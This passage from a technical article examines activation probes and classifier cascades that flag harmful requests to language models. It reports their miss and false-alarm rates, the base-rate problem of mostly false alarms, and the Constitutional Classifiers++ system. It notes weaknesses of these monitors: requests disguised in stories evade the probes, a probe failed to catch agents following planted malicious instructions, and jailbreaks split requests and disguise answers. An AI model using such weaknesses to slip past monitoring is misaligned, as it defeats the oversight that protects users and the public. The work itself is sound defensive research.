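Here $v_j$ is the score for token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight. A short harmful passage can now determine the result, but so can a short harmless passage that scores highly. The MultiMax probe in the table goes further and uses the highest-scoring individual tokens.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
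|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0% | 38.5% | 82.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The selected probe nearly solves the length problem with a modest increase in false alarms. MultiMax catches every long attack but also flags most ordinary long prompts. None of the probes handles disguised attacks well, in which another model has hidden the request in a story. False alarms also depend on the subject. The selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7 percent of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

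Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the uncertain ones, about 8 percent of the total. This combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges are wide.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe that reads every layer at once. They averaged its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one unusual token couldn't raise an alarm. They also changed the training loss, because their labels covered whole conversations and a harmful conversation can begin harmlessly. With $\bar z_t$ as the averaged score at token $t$, each token's error gets the weight

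$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens that look harmless get little weight, so training doesn't force the probe to flag a harmless opening because of what comes later. Each change improved the probe, and together they worked best. At a threshold that flags 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations, about 1.4 percent of recorded attacks still succeeded.

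In the full system, the probe passes suspicious conversations to a second classifier, and a weighted average of their scores determines whether to flag them for refusal. During a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability.

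Labelling individual passages rather than whole sessions also helps probes locate harmful content. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, labelled over a million passages from sessions with AI agents. Their probe is a small neural network that keeps a running memory of the session. It caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged 5.44 percent of harmless sessions. In matched comparisons, probes trained on one label per session were much worse at locating harmful passages but slightly better at recognising which sessions contained any.

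The same threshold produced different false-alarm rates on different data. The probe flagged 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions and 6.93 percent of harmless sessions in the test set's deployment data. It also flagged 21.0 percent of passages labelled harmless in sessions that contained harm, compared with 0.80 percent in entirely harmless sessions. The probe may be reacting partly to the surrounding subject, although Alfano and colleagues inspected some of these passages and thought many were harmful.

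### Why most alarms can be false

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a probe flags can be harmless, even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The probe would flag 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
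|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The probe classifies 99.0 percent of all requests correctly, yet only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94 percent. (A probe that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.99 percent.) In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of these that the probe catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate,

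$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

For half the alarms to be right in this example, $f$ would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.0095 percent. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would not reveal this problem, because 99 percent of the original probe's alarms on it would be right.

A second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the probe. If it also catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's, both will flag about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so 47 percent of the requests flagged by both are harmful. Real classifiers aren't independent, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other.

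At the rates measured in the trial, the probe would escalate 55,000 out of a million requests, and the system would refuse 500. If only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes. The true number of harmful requests is unknown, and a company might accept 400 mistakes in a million. It could hardly accept 55,000 refusals, so the probe only escalates requests rather than refusing them.

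Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a probe with a 5 percent false-alarm rate per check has a 40 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm over ten independent checks, since $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$. Gao also tested whether a probe could predict when an AI agent would follow malicious instructions planted in its data. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold chosen for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

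### What carries over to censorship

Frank's control questions have the same form as the sensitive ones, so his probes avoid one of the problems that Wang and colleagues found. To check whether the probes depend on names, a test could include sensitive questions without the usual words, for example by using "May 35th", a Chinese euphemism for 4 June 1989. Held-out topics don't test this if the questions on every topic use its standard names.

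The same base-rate problem applies to topic probes. Suppose one in 1,000 questions in a set of chat logs is politically sensitive in China. A probe that caught every sensitive question but had a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 50 ordinary questions for each sensitive one. Frank's data included only 24 control questions, too few to rule out such a rate even for the models with perfect held-out scores. Gao calculates that it takes at least 59 independent negative cases to set a threshold with 95 percent confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent.

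Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest probing censored models at more than one token. A probe at the end of the input may be detecting the coming refusal, while one at the end of the question may be detecting the topic. Comparing sensitive questions that a model answers with ordinary ones that it refuses would help show what each probe is detecting.

### Prediction and explanation

A probe used as a monitor only needs to predict reliably on the traffic it will face, so it is acceptable for it to recognise harmful requests by their vocabulary until that vocabulary changes. Relying on vocabulary would still undermine a claim that the model represents harm, even if the probe never made a mistake.

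Some changes that improve a probe as a monitor also make its results weaker evidence about the model. A probe that combines every layer may use information that the model ignores. A neural-network probe trained on a million passages can learn to infer harmfulness from hidden states that contain only the wording.

A probe's accurate predictions are not evidence that the model has a hidden intention. Gao notes that a fixed model computes its hidden states from the input, so they contain no information about the outcome beyond what the full input provides. Using a probe may still take much less computation than making the same prediction from the text.

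To explain why a model gives an answer, researchers have to change something inside it, as they tried to do in the head-level tests of Qwen3-8B. They could adapt the question that Zhao and colleagues added to prompts. The new question would ask whether a prompt is politically sensitive in China, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Researchers would then add either a sensitivity direction or a refusal direction to the model's activations. If both directions made the model refuse ordinary questions, but only the sensitivity direction changed "No" to "Certainly" for those questions, that would be good evidence that the model represents sensitivity separately from refusal. State-aligned framing would need a different test because it has no standard refusal words.

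Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the model knows the censored facts. That evidence has to come from the model's answers, and the method used to get them can distort them. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks that split up requests and disguised the answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one jailbreak and 49 percent with the other. If a censored model gives wrong facts under a similar jailbreak, the jailbreak may be the reason.
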